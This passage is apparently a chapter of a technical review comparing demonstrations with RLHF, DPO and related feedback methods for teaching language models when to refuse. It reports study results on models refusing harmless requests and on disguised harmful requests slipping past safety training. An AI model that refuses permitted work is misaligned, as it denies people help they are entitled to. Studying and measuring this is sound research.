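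A modest number of demonstrations can raise the probability of an answer from one in a million to a few per cent, and feedback can then reinforce it. Goldberg (2023) makes this point about a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines a question because it lacks the information to answer. If the model never gives the answer "I don't know", nobody can reward it for doing so, so Goldberg suggests starting with some supervised examples.

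A related difficulty arises when all the sampled answers get the same mark, because many current algorithms score an answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) points out that right-or-wrong rewards provide no signal if every answer is wrong, whereas a judge with a graded scale may still rank them. For the bank request, a judge could favour a vaguer scam message over a polished one, which might move the model slightly in the right direction but wouldn't show it a refusal.

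When a model already succeeds some of the time, demonstrations can also improve it much faster at first than reinforcement learning. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the two methods on tasks with automatically checked answers. One pass through the demonstrations raised a small model's average reward on the hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of reinforcement learning without demonstrations left it at 0.314. Fifteen steps is a very short run, so the comparison doesn't show what reinforcement learning could eventually achieve.

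### Rejection sampling and direct preference optimisation

Developers can also use the reward model without PPO. In *rejection sampling*, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developer uses that answer as a demonstration for SFT. With the starting probabilities in the table above and ten samples, the selected answer would be a good refusal 40% of the time, a clumsy refusal 49% and compliance 11%. This is close to the result of the formula, although no human has written a refusal. If the good refusal starts with a probability of one in a million, rejection sampling fails for the same reason as PPO.

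Touvron and colleagues used only rejection sampling for the first four rounds of RLHF on Llama 2, then added PPO. At first, each round used only answers from the round before. The third version got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems, so they began to include the best answers from all earlier rounds. Only the largest model wrote answers for rejection sampling. The smaller models were trained on the selected answers, so their data was not on-policy.

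*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) removes the reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best solution gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so the reward for an answer depends on how much more likely the best model is to give it than the reference model. When this expression replaces $r$ in the reward model's loss, the terms with $Z(x)$ cancel because both answers have the same prompt. The result is a loss for the chat model itself:

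$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The original form, often called offline DPO, uses a fixed set of comparisons between answers that other models may have written. It needs no new samples, so it is simpler than PPO and takes less compute. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an iterative form in which the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a separate preference model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on that pair. Repeating this every round takes more compute than offline DPO.

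| Method | Who writes the answers | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | The model, throughout training | Yes |
| Rejection sampling | Usually the model at the start of each round | Approximately |
| Offline DPO | Whichever models wrote the stored answers | Usually not |
| Iterative DPO | The model at the start of each round | Approximately |

Feedback can be on a model's own answers or on answers from elsewhere. For example, a developer that runs offline DPO on another company's comparisons is using judgements of answers its own model didn't write.

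### What feedback adds

Demonstrations show a model only what to do. Goldberg argues that this lets a demonstrator mislead the learner simply by omitting important examples. A learner that gets feedback can test its own guess and find out that it is wrong. If a model has concluded from the four lock-picking demonstrations that it should refuse the whole topic, it will refuse the request about the practice lock, and a judge can give that refusal a low score. The argument assumes, however, that the learner can ask about anything. In RLHF the developer chooses the prompts, so the model's mistake is found only if somebody includes the request about the practice lock.

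*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) provides a mathematical parallel to over-refusal. The researchers fine-tuned a model on demonstrations that all gave counterexamples to false statements. The model had recognised true theorems 27% of the time before this training, but afterwards it never did and invented counterexamples instead. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks of the model's own attempts then raised the figure to 65%. The feedback corrected an error that the demonstrations had caused, though a more balanced set of demonstrations might have prevented it.

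Sampling a model's own answers adds little without feedback on their quality. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) considered a method that always treats the demonstration as better than the model's own answer. They proved that one version of it changes the model, on average, in exactly the same way as SFT. The model's own answers became informative only when something distinguished the good ones from the bad.

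Giving feedback also requires only the ability to judge answers, which can be easier than writing them. A reviewer who couldn't write a tactful reply to someone in distress may recognise which of two replies is kinder. The same can be true of models. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-parameter judge produced slightly better instruction-following than supervised fine-tuning that relied on a model six times as large. *ReSyn* (2026) had a language model write either answers to problems or programs that check answers, and models trained with the checking programs improved faster than those trained with the answers. A judge still has to know the refusal policy, and raters disagree most about partial help, where good demonstrations are also hardest to write.

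A reward model can score answers that nobody has labelled. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but once it had trained the reward models, it could score any number of new answers. The scores become less reliable as the chat model changes, so Meta collected new comparisons of answers from its latest models every week.

### Whether errors build up over an answer

An older argument for feedback comes from robotics and games. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how exposure bias, the mismatch between the training text and the model's own output, can make small errors compound. Suppose a learner imitates an expert for $T$ steps and has a probability $\epsilon$ of making a mistake at each step while it remains in situations that the expert also encountered. After one mistake it may reach a situation that no demonstration covers,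 and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong as well. The expected number of mistakes is then roughly

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of the length. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ it comes to 0.2 mistakes in a 20-word answer and 45 in a 300-word one. If mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes, the totals would be 0.02 and 0.3.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations, then acts for itself while the expert records the right action for each situation it reaches. The developer adds these corrections to the data, retrains the learner and repeats the process. The extra loss now grows as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single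 mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, $u$ is small and the growth is linear in $T$. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger loses its advantage.

For a chat model, DAgger would mean showing an annotator a scam message the model has half written and asking for the right next word. RLHF also trains the model on text it has produced itself, but it scores the complete answer and doesn't supply the correction. Swamy and colleagues doubt that the argument about recovering from mistakes applies to language models, because a model can't delete what it has written. A model can still recover from an early mistake by stopping after "Sure, here is the message" and refusing, but once it has written the message, refusing can't undo that.

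More recent theory has weakened the case that imitation compounds errors. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitation with the loss that SFT uses. Because this loss adds up the log probabilities of all the words, it measures how well the model reproduces complete answers. Foster and colleagues therefore considered the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in an answer, instead of counting errors step by step. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner falls short of the expert by no more than

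$$8R\,\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $M$ is the number of candidate models that training chooses between, and $R$ is the largest possible total reward. If every step can earn up to one point, $R$ equals the length, so the error grows linearly, as with DAgger. If one judgement covers the whole answer, $R$ is fixed and length has no direct effect.

This result requires that one of the candidate models can match the expert exactly, and it is strongest when the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues found that consulting the expert during training can't improve on the result in general. When the expert's answers vary, as annotators' refusals do, the error shrinks more slowly as demonstrations accumulate, and the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of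 the answer's length if every step earns a reward. Consulting the expert doesn't remove that problem either without further assumptions. In small tests with generated text, length made little difference to the imitator's performance, though the pattern was less clear than in the games and control tasks.

Neither the old result nor the new one matters much for a short refusal. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is too short for many errors to accumulate, and the first few words largely determine whether the model refuses. For an unfamiliar request, $\epsilon$ itself may be the problem, because the model can go wrong on the first word. Compounding errors are a more plausible concern in long, partly helpful answers, or when an agent makes a series of tool calls.

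### Whether judging is easier than writing

It is not obvious why using a reward model should help. The reward model learns about preferences only from the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about them than the comparisons do. Sampling from the chat model doesn't add any either. Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and offline DPO lead to the same best models if training finds the exact optimum and the reward model and the chat model can represent the same set of preferences. When there is a reference model, the chat model must also be able to represent the ideal solution.

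In practice, training on the model's own answers still helped. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports experiments on summarising Reddit posts. The researchers used the DPO loss throughout and changed only the training pairs. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original human comparisons picked the best and the worst. GPT-4o then judged how often the trained model's summaries beat human-written ones.

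| Training of a 1.4-billion-parameter model | Summaries preferred to human ones |
|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 49.7% |
| SFT, then two passes of offline DPO | 52.2% |
| SFT, then online DPO | 56.1% |
| SFT, then offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% |

Online DPO did better than offline DPO with the same number of training steps and no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues propose that this is because recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, which they call the *generation-verification gap*. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a given set of comparisons may be enough to train a good judge but not a good writer. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that do well by that simple judge's standards, instead of among all possible models.

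The researchers tested in several ways whether online training helps because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the chat model was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of the same size, which suggests that judging was simpler. They also tried tasks where judging should be no simpler than writing, for which the explanation predicts no benefit. For two-word summaries, online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the score was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, which is as hard to predict as the summary is to write, online DPO made no improvement. The researchers also tested five other explanations and found evidence against each, though they acknowledge that some may still contribute.

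Hard refusals are short, and almost any chat model can write one. The difficulty is knowing when to refuse. A judge has to make the same decision, so if feedback helps because judging an answer is easier than writing one, it should add little to demonstrations of hard refusals. But the judge can also see the finished answer. A disguised request may look innocent while the scam message it produces is obviously a scam. Soft refusals and safe-completions are longer and can go wrong in more ways, so judging them is probably easier than writing them, and feedback should help more.

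Results on other tasks also suggest that the benefit of feedback depends heavily on the task. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, a model trained with a small learned judge reached about 85% accuracy on one task, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same reference answers reached about 0.5%. On another task, SFT alone reached about 94%, possibly because the model had less need to reason before answering.

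*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO when the conditions that make them equivalent fail. If the reward model can represent people's true preferences but the chat model can't represent the ideal behaviour, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model falls short, DPO has the advantage because it avoids the faulty reward model. When both models fall short in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

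Shi and colleagues also found an advantage for RLHF when comparisons are scarce. In their example, an answer has $d$ features, but only $k$ of them affect people's preferences. With $n$ comparisons, the error of DPO is at least proportional to $d/n$, while a suitable reward model can reduce the error to about $(k \log d)/n$. If five of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are 1,000 and about 35, ignoring constants. A refusal policy might also depend on few features if the judge mainly has to check whether an answer contains usable instructions, but not if the right response depends on many details of the context.

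### Coverage in preference learning

The model's own answers also reveal changes that a fixed set of comparisons would miss. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) studied this in terms of response coverage in *The Importance of Online Data*. Suppose the stored comparisons for the bank request include only compliance and the clumsy refusal, and people prefer the refusal 95% of the time. With the starting probabilities from the earlier example, the DPO loss is lowest when compliance is about 0.27 times as likely as the clumsy refusal. The model could reach that ratio by complying 20% of the time and giving the clumsy refusal 75% of the time. It would have the same loss if it complied 2% of the time, gave the clumsy refusal 7.5% of the time, and spent the other 90.5% producing nonsense that appears in none of the comparisons.

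RLHF would catch this, because the model would produce the nonsense during training. The penalty for moving away from the reference model would then be very large, even if the reward model had no opinion about nonsense. Song and colleagues proved that offline DPO needs *global coverage*, which means that

$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every answer and every model that training could produce. RLHF needs this only for models that stay fairly close to the reference model. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, the penalty keeps the KL divergence below $2R/\beta$. In the worked example that limit is 4, and the actual divergence was 1.17.

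If this explanation is right, the model's own answers should help even if nobody judges them. Song and colleagues tested a hybrid that trains on stored comparisons with DPO but applies the penalty to new, unlabelled answers. On the summarisation task, a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with the hybrid, and its KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. The hybrid still did not match published results for PPO, so the penalty accounts for only part of the difference. Swamy and colleagues also concluded from their own tests that better control of the distance from the reference model was not the whole explanation.

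*Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports that during offline DPO on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, the model kept getting better at ranking stored answers it had not trained on. But its own answers improved at first and then got worse. In RLHF, the reward score and the quality of the answers rose together throughout the run.

New answers can also make later comparisons more informative. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analysed DPO in rounds, where the updated model generates new answers for each round. The first round makes good answers more common, so the second round includes more of them and judges can distinguish between them more precisely. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of comparisons proportional to $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while a method that only ever samples from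 the original model may need a number proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, the factors that multiply $C$ are about 5 and 10,000.

Kim and colleagues assume that judges' preferences follow the same formula as the reward model's loss, and that the model being trained is much simpler than a real chat model. The first round must also be large enough to contain some information about good answers. If the good refusal starts with a probability of one in a million, $C$ is enormous for either method, and demonstrations are still the practical way to begin.

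All of this work takes its prompts from a fixed source, so it leaves prompt coverage aside.

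## What comparisons of demonstrations and feedback have found

A clean comparison of feedback and demonstrations would use each method to train a copy of the same model, with the same harmful and harmless prompts, the same amount of computation, and equally good information about the right answers. It would then measure how often each copy complied with harmful requests and refused harmless ones, including kinds of request that were not covered in training. Each published experiment meets only some of these conditions.

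### OpenAI's results after each stage of training

Mu and colleagues trained three versions of a medium-sized model and measured each after SFT and again after reinforcement learning. The helpful-only version learned from demonstrations and comparisons that contained no unsafe requests. The human-data version added annotators' ideal answers and ratings for about 5,900 safety prompts. The rule-based version used the same prompts, but a language model wrote the ideal answers, and *rule-based rewards* replaced the annotators' ratings.

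For a rule-based reward, a grading model estimates the probability that an answer has each of about 20 features, such as a short apology, a judgmental remark or forbidden content. The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ is the score from the helpful-only reward model and $\phi_i$ is the estimated probability of feature $i$. The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ so that, for a request the model should refuse, an ideal refusal would score above a clumsy or judgmental one, and any refusal above an answer with forbidden content.

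| Version | Free of forbidden content: after SFT | After RL | Allowed requests not refused: after SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 71.1% | 84.9% | 97.3% | 95.6% |
| Human data | 90.9% | 99.3% | 88.7% | 75.3% |
| Rule-based | 89.7% | 94.5% | 90.0% | 93.7% |

(The paper's own listing of these results appears to have the headings of the two measures swapped. The reading given here fits its text.)

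Adding human demonstrations to SFT cut the share of answers with forbidden content from 28.9% to 9.1%, and human feedback then cut it to 0.7%. But the feedback raised the share of allowed requests refused from 11.3% to 24.7%, even though the researchers had corrected the imbalance that made an earlier model refuse everything. The rule-based version started reinforcement learning with almost the same rates and lowered both. Feedback can therefore increase or reduce over-refusal, depending on what it rewards.

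The helpful-only version became safer during reinforcement learning even though none of its feedback concerned unsafe requests, so some of the improvement between the two stages may not come from safety feedback. Mu and colleagues suggest that the feedback this version received encouraged politeness in general, which may go along with safety.

The researchers removed each of the two sources of safety training from the rule-based recipe in turn to separate their effects. All the results below were measured after reinforcement learning.

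| Safety training included | Free of forbidden content | Allowed requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Demonstrations only | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| Safety reward only | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| Both | 94.5% | 93.7% |

Leaving out the safety reward lowered safety by about five points. Leaving out the demonstrations made no clear difference to safety, since the standard errors are about one point, but it raised refusals of allowed requests from 6.3% to 11.2%. In the finished model, the demonstrations therefore mainly reduced over-refusal, although in the first table they seem to account for most of the safety.

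The version with demonstrations only is informative in another way. After SFT it refused 10% of allowed requests, and reinforcement learning for helpfulness alone reduced this to 4.4% while safety barely changed. The full recipe reduced it only to 6.3%. General training in helpfulness may therefore explain the drop in over-refusal in the rule-based version, rather than the rules. (The comparison with the "neither" row is less clean, because that version's reinforcement learning used no safety prompts.)

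Feedback also raised safety more than demonstrations did when human data was scarce. With 518 rated answers in total, human demonstrations raised safety after SFT from 71.1% to 75.6%. Feedback then raised it to 94.9%, but the model refused 28.5% of allowed requests. Reinforcement learning still used the full set of safety prompts, so the model practised on far more requests than the annotators had rated.

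The test prompts were not in the training data but covered the same content areas under the same policy, so these are mostly results on familiar kinds of request. A version of the grader that supplied the rule-based reward also produced the scores, which may favour the model trained on that reward. Mu and colleagues also tested larger models on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat. The share of answers free of forbidden content was 69.3% for the helpful-only model, 99.8% with human data and 96.0% with rule-based rewards. These models had gone through both training stages, so the results don't show how much each stage contributed on real users' requests.

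### Llama 2's safety feedback

Meta compared two intermediate versions of Llama 2's chat model, one trained with adversarial safety prompts during RLHF and one without. On Meta's safety test, the version trained with these prompts received higher scores from the safety reward model, and far fewer of its answers scored near zero. Helpfulness scores stayed about the same. These results are only weak evidence that feedback made the model safer by correcting some of the rare failures left over from SFT, because the training aimed to raise the same safety scores.

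Meta also gives an example in which an early supervised version writes an email begging for $10,000 under false pretences, while the final version refuses. The final version had gone through several more rounds of training, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

When Meta tested the effect of varying the amount of safety data, it produced all six versions of the model by fine-tuning the pretrained model for two passes with the data recipe from the supervised stage. Although Meta presents this experiment as part of its work on safety RLHF, the rise in safety scores is therefore not clear evidence that feedback helps. If anything, it suggests that supervised examples keep helping well beyond the few thousand at which Meta stopped collecting safety demonstrations from annotators.

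Meta's testers tried to provoke violations, which gave a check that didn't depend on the reward model. Over several rounds, the number of successful prompts per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The testers could invent new requests each time, so this is some evidence of progress on unfamiliar ones. But Meta used the results in both fine-tuning and feedback, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the fall.

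### SFT and reinforcement learning on the same prompts

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, which found that SFT on refusals could make a model decline maths problems, also trained the same model with reinforcement learning. The reward came from a rule-based check of whether the answer was harmful. Both methods used the same harmful prompts, mixed with either general harmless prompts or harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones.

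| | SFT, general prompts | RL, general prompts | SFT, matched prompts | RL, matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 57.2% | 6.7% | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Maths problems refused | 95.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Harmless but alarming requests refused | 99.9% | 98.5% | 59.2% | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 1.4% | 8.2% | 8.0% | 25.3% |

With general prompts, reinforcement learning avoided the collapse into refusing almost everything, probably because the penalty for moving away from the original model discourages changes that earn no reward, such as refusing to do sums. On harmless requests that looked alarming, however, the choice of method changed results by about two points or less, compared with about 40 for the choice of prompts. Feedback did not teach the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when the training prompts left out borderline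 cases.

Models trained by reinforcement learning also refused fewer harmful requests than models trained by SFT, especially with matched prompts. Part of this difference may come from counting refusals by their stock phrases, which SFT trains a model to use. A model trained by reinforcement learning may decline in other words, so the count would miss some of its refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, making it look less safe and less prone to over-refusal than it was. Such miscounting is unlikely to explain the result for maths problems, since a model has little reason to decline those in unusual words.

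Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, ran a similar comparison on *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained the same starting models with either SFT or reinforcement learning, using prompts from STAR-1, a small safety dataset whose demonstrations include reasoning. AttaQ is a set of hostile questions, and a reward model scores the answers from 0 to 1. The AIR-Bench figure is the share of risky requests that the model refused, as judged by GPT-4o.

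| Model and test | Before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AttaQ | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIR-Bench | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Reinforcement learning did better than SFT in every row, but SFT achieved most of the same improvement for the DeepSeek model. The choice of demonstrations mattered more than the choice of method. With SafeChain, another safety dataset, SFT left the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score at 0.37 and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.73 to 0.49.

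The same demonstrations also helped some models much more than others. SFT on STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39, but raised the score of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02. Granite scored higher before the training but lower after it. Jia and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations suited the DeepSeek model because a larger model of the same family, DeepSeek-R1, had written them. They found that the DeepSeek model gave higher probabilities than Granite did to the least predictable words in the demonstrations, which fits this explanation. In reinforcement learning, each model writes its own answers, so this mismatch between model and demonstrations doesn't arise.

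Reinforcement learning also seemed to damage other abilities less, though not consistently. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the DeepSeek model scored 49.2% before training, 47.5% after SFT and 49.7% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B, however, scored higher after SFT (59.8%) than after reinforcement learning (58.3%).

The comparison has two serious limits. Jia and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so a model that had simply become more reluctant to answer anything would also score higher on AIR-Bench. The training information also differed, even though the prompts were the same, because the reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on preference data that was not used to train the SFT version.

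### Training on comparisons without new answers

Many developers use feedback in the form of stored comparisons, as in offline DPO. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared SFT, SFT on demonstrations that gave reasons for the decision to comply or refuse, and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), a method related to DPO. ORPO imitates the preferred answer, as SFT does, but adds a loss term that makes this answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers trained three pretrained models with each method, then tested them on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and on 250 harmless requests written to look suspicious.

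| | Before | SFT | SFT with reasons | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disguised requests answered unsafely** | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

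ORPO beat plain SFT on both kinds of error in all three models. This is an impressive result for comparisons, because reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other. But the better results may come partly from the prompts. The SFT models learned from 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts built to supply pairs of answers. ORPO also seems to have reduced general knowledge somewhat. On 200 exam questions, the Llama model answered 28.5% correctly after ORPO and 35.5% after SFT.

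Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method had all three properties they wanted: refusal spread over many parts of the network, safety that does not reduce other abilities, and mistakes that can be corrected with small targeted edits. Two of these properties concern the model's internals, so the conclusion provides little evidence about whether demonstrations or comparisons generalize better to new requests.

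In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of using the same comparisons between answers, on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with SFT on ordinary instructions, then added feedback on ordinary and harmful prompts. Besides PPO, DPO and ORPO, they tried KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which uses answers individually marked good or bad instead of pairs. They also generated 16 answers with the SFT model, without further training, and used the reward model to pick the best. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model accepted, with answers sampled at a temperature of 1.

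| Method | Same source as training | BeaverTails requests | DataAdvisor requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without safety data | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 SFT answers | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

On familiar requests, the four trained methods were within seven points of each other. On the DataAdvisor requests, the share wrongly accepted ranged from 2.0% to 45.8%, so testing only on familiar requests would have hidden most of the difference. The results also show that the effect of feedback can carry over to requests that received none. When the reward model was used only to pick from the SFT model's answers, 73.9% of the DataAdvisor requests were still wrongly accepted. PPO with the same reward model reduced this to 2.0%, even though it wasn't trained on any DataAdvisor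 requests.

The SFT model had seen no refusals, so its results are not a fair test of demonstrations. ORPO's result gives a hint of what safety demonstrations might have done, since ORPO includes imitation of the safe answers. Janiak and colleagues suspect that this supervised part is why it generalized so poorly. An SFT model trained on the same safe answers might well have done no better, but they didn't train one. The tests of over-refusal also didn't include harmless requests written to look alarming.

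The two studies' results for ORPO are compatible. It was the strongest method in Nguyen and colleagues' study, which compared it only with forms of SFT, and the weakest trained method in Janiak and colleagues' study, which compared it mainly with other ways of using feedback.

### Adding comparisons after safety demonstrations

Most real training recipes use comparisons after demonstrations that already include refusals. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested this order on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless human-written Arabic prompts. For DPO, they used 10,000 pairs ranking a refusal above a harmful answer and 10,000 ranking a helpful answer above a refusal. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless prompts refused.

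| Model | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 86.2% / 19.4% | 92.3% / 16.5% | 88.1% / 16.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.6% / 10.6% | 92.8% / 22.0% | 96.2% / 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.1% / 9.5% | 92.8% / 22.6% | 86.1% / 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% / 8.3% | 92.4% / 18.6% | 89.5% / 13.7% |

DPO made three models refuse fewer harmful and harmless prompts and made the Llama model refuse more of both, so it did not improve both measures for any model. The comparison is biased in favour of SFT, because the researchers tried several mixtures of demonstrations for each model and chose one by its results on these same prompts. DPO was also unstable. With a different set of harmless pairs, two runs on the Llama model that differed in the order of the training examples refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts.

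Zbib and colleagues also tested SFT on Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters, which the safety demonstrations did not include. Across five models, SFT raised refusals of harmful prompts by an average of 15.8 points in the main test and 8.9 points in the Arabizi test, which used different prompts. Slightly more than half the benefit therefore seems to have carried over, though the automatic judge was less accurate on Arabizi. The researchers did not report DPO results for Arabizi, so it is unknown whether the benefit of training on comparisons would have carried over better.

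A test in Hausa initially seems more favourable to DPO. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on up to 10,000 translated safety prompts. After SFT on the 3,000 human-corrected examples, the model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts, and DPO reduced this to 11.0%. With all 10,000 examples, DPO reduced the rate from 24.5% to 11.0%. The original model and every trained version refused all the harmful prompts.

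But the original model had refused only 9.6% of harmless prompts. Its refusals in Hausa were mostly very poor, with an average quality score of 0.021 out of 1. SFT on the corrected examples raised this score to 0.238, and DPO then lowered it to 0.023. The helpfulness score also returned almost exactly to its original value. DPO may therefore have reduced over-refusal mainly by undoing what the model had learned from the demonstrations.

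The effect of preference training also depends on what raters are judging. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models that had already learned to refuse went through DPO on general human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two answers. Their refusals of harmful prompts fell by an average of 9.1 percentage points across three test sets. The drop was 6.8 points in models whose final pretraining data had included safety material. Users who vote for the more useful answer are not asked to enforce a developer's refusal policy, and training on their votes can weaken a model's adherence to it.

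### Cases where demonstrations were enough

Bianchi and colleagues' *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) is the best-known evidence that a small number of demonstrations can be effective. Adding a few hundred safety examples to ordinary instruction data made Llama models much safer, but adding more led them to refuse harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* notes that such training usually leaves a model's general abilities intact. Bianchi and colleagues did not test training on feedback, so their results don't show whether it would have achieved more.

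*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) directly compared demonstrations with feedback, though on general instructions rather than refusals. In common recipes of the time, a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, and the stronger GPT-4 then judged the answers. Feedback improved the results, but it also added information from a stronger model. When GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations too, SFT alone matched or beat the recipes with feedback.

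The same problem affects the comparison by Jia and colleagues, which took its reward from an outside model. It affects the human-data version of Mu and colleagues' model much less, because the same annotators wrote or chose the ideal answers and gave the ratings. In that version, feedback made the model safer than demonstrations alone did, but it also led to many more needless refusals.

### How the gain divides on familiar and unfamiliar requests

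One rough way to divide the credit is to ask how much of the total improvement in safety a model already has after SFT. If $u$ is the rate of unsafe answers, the share is

$$\frac{u_{\text{before}} - u_{\text{SFT}}}{u_{\text{before}} - u_{\text{feedback}}}$$

For AIR-Bench, $u$ is the share of risky requests that the model did not refuse.

| Experiment | Test requests | Share reached by SFT |
|---|---|---|
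| Mu and colleagues, human data | New prompts of familiar kinds | 70% |
| Mu and colleagues, rule-based | New prompts of familiar kinds | 79% |
| Jia and colleagues, DeepSeek model | AIR-Bench | About 80% |
| Jia and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | AIR-Bench | About 60% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Disguised requests | 23% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | Disguised requests | 27% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Disguised requests | 49% |

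On familiar kinds of request, training on demonstrations achieved most of the safety of the full recipe. On disguised requests, it achieved between a quarter and a half of the safety of training with comparisons. The second estimate is much less certain because it comes from one study in which the two methods used different training prompts. AIR-Bench falls between these two cases because it covers many kinds of risk for which a small training set such as STAR-1 may have few examples.

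These shares don't show what would happen if a developer left out the demonstrations. In Mu and colleagues' rule-based recipe, SFT achieved 79% of the safety gain, but reinforcement learning ended at the same level of safety with or without safety demonstrations. The shares also exclude over-refusal, on which feedback had no consistent effect.

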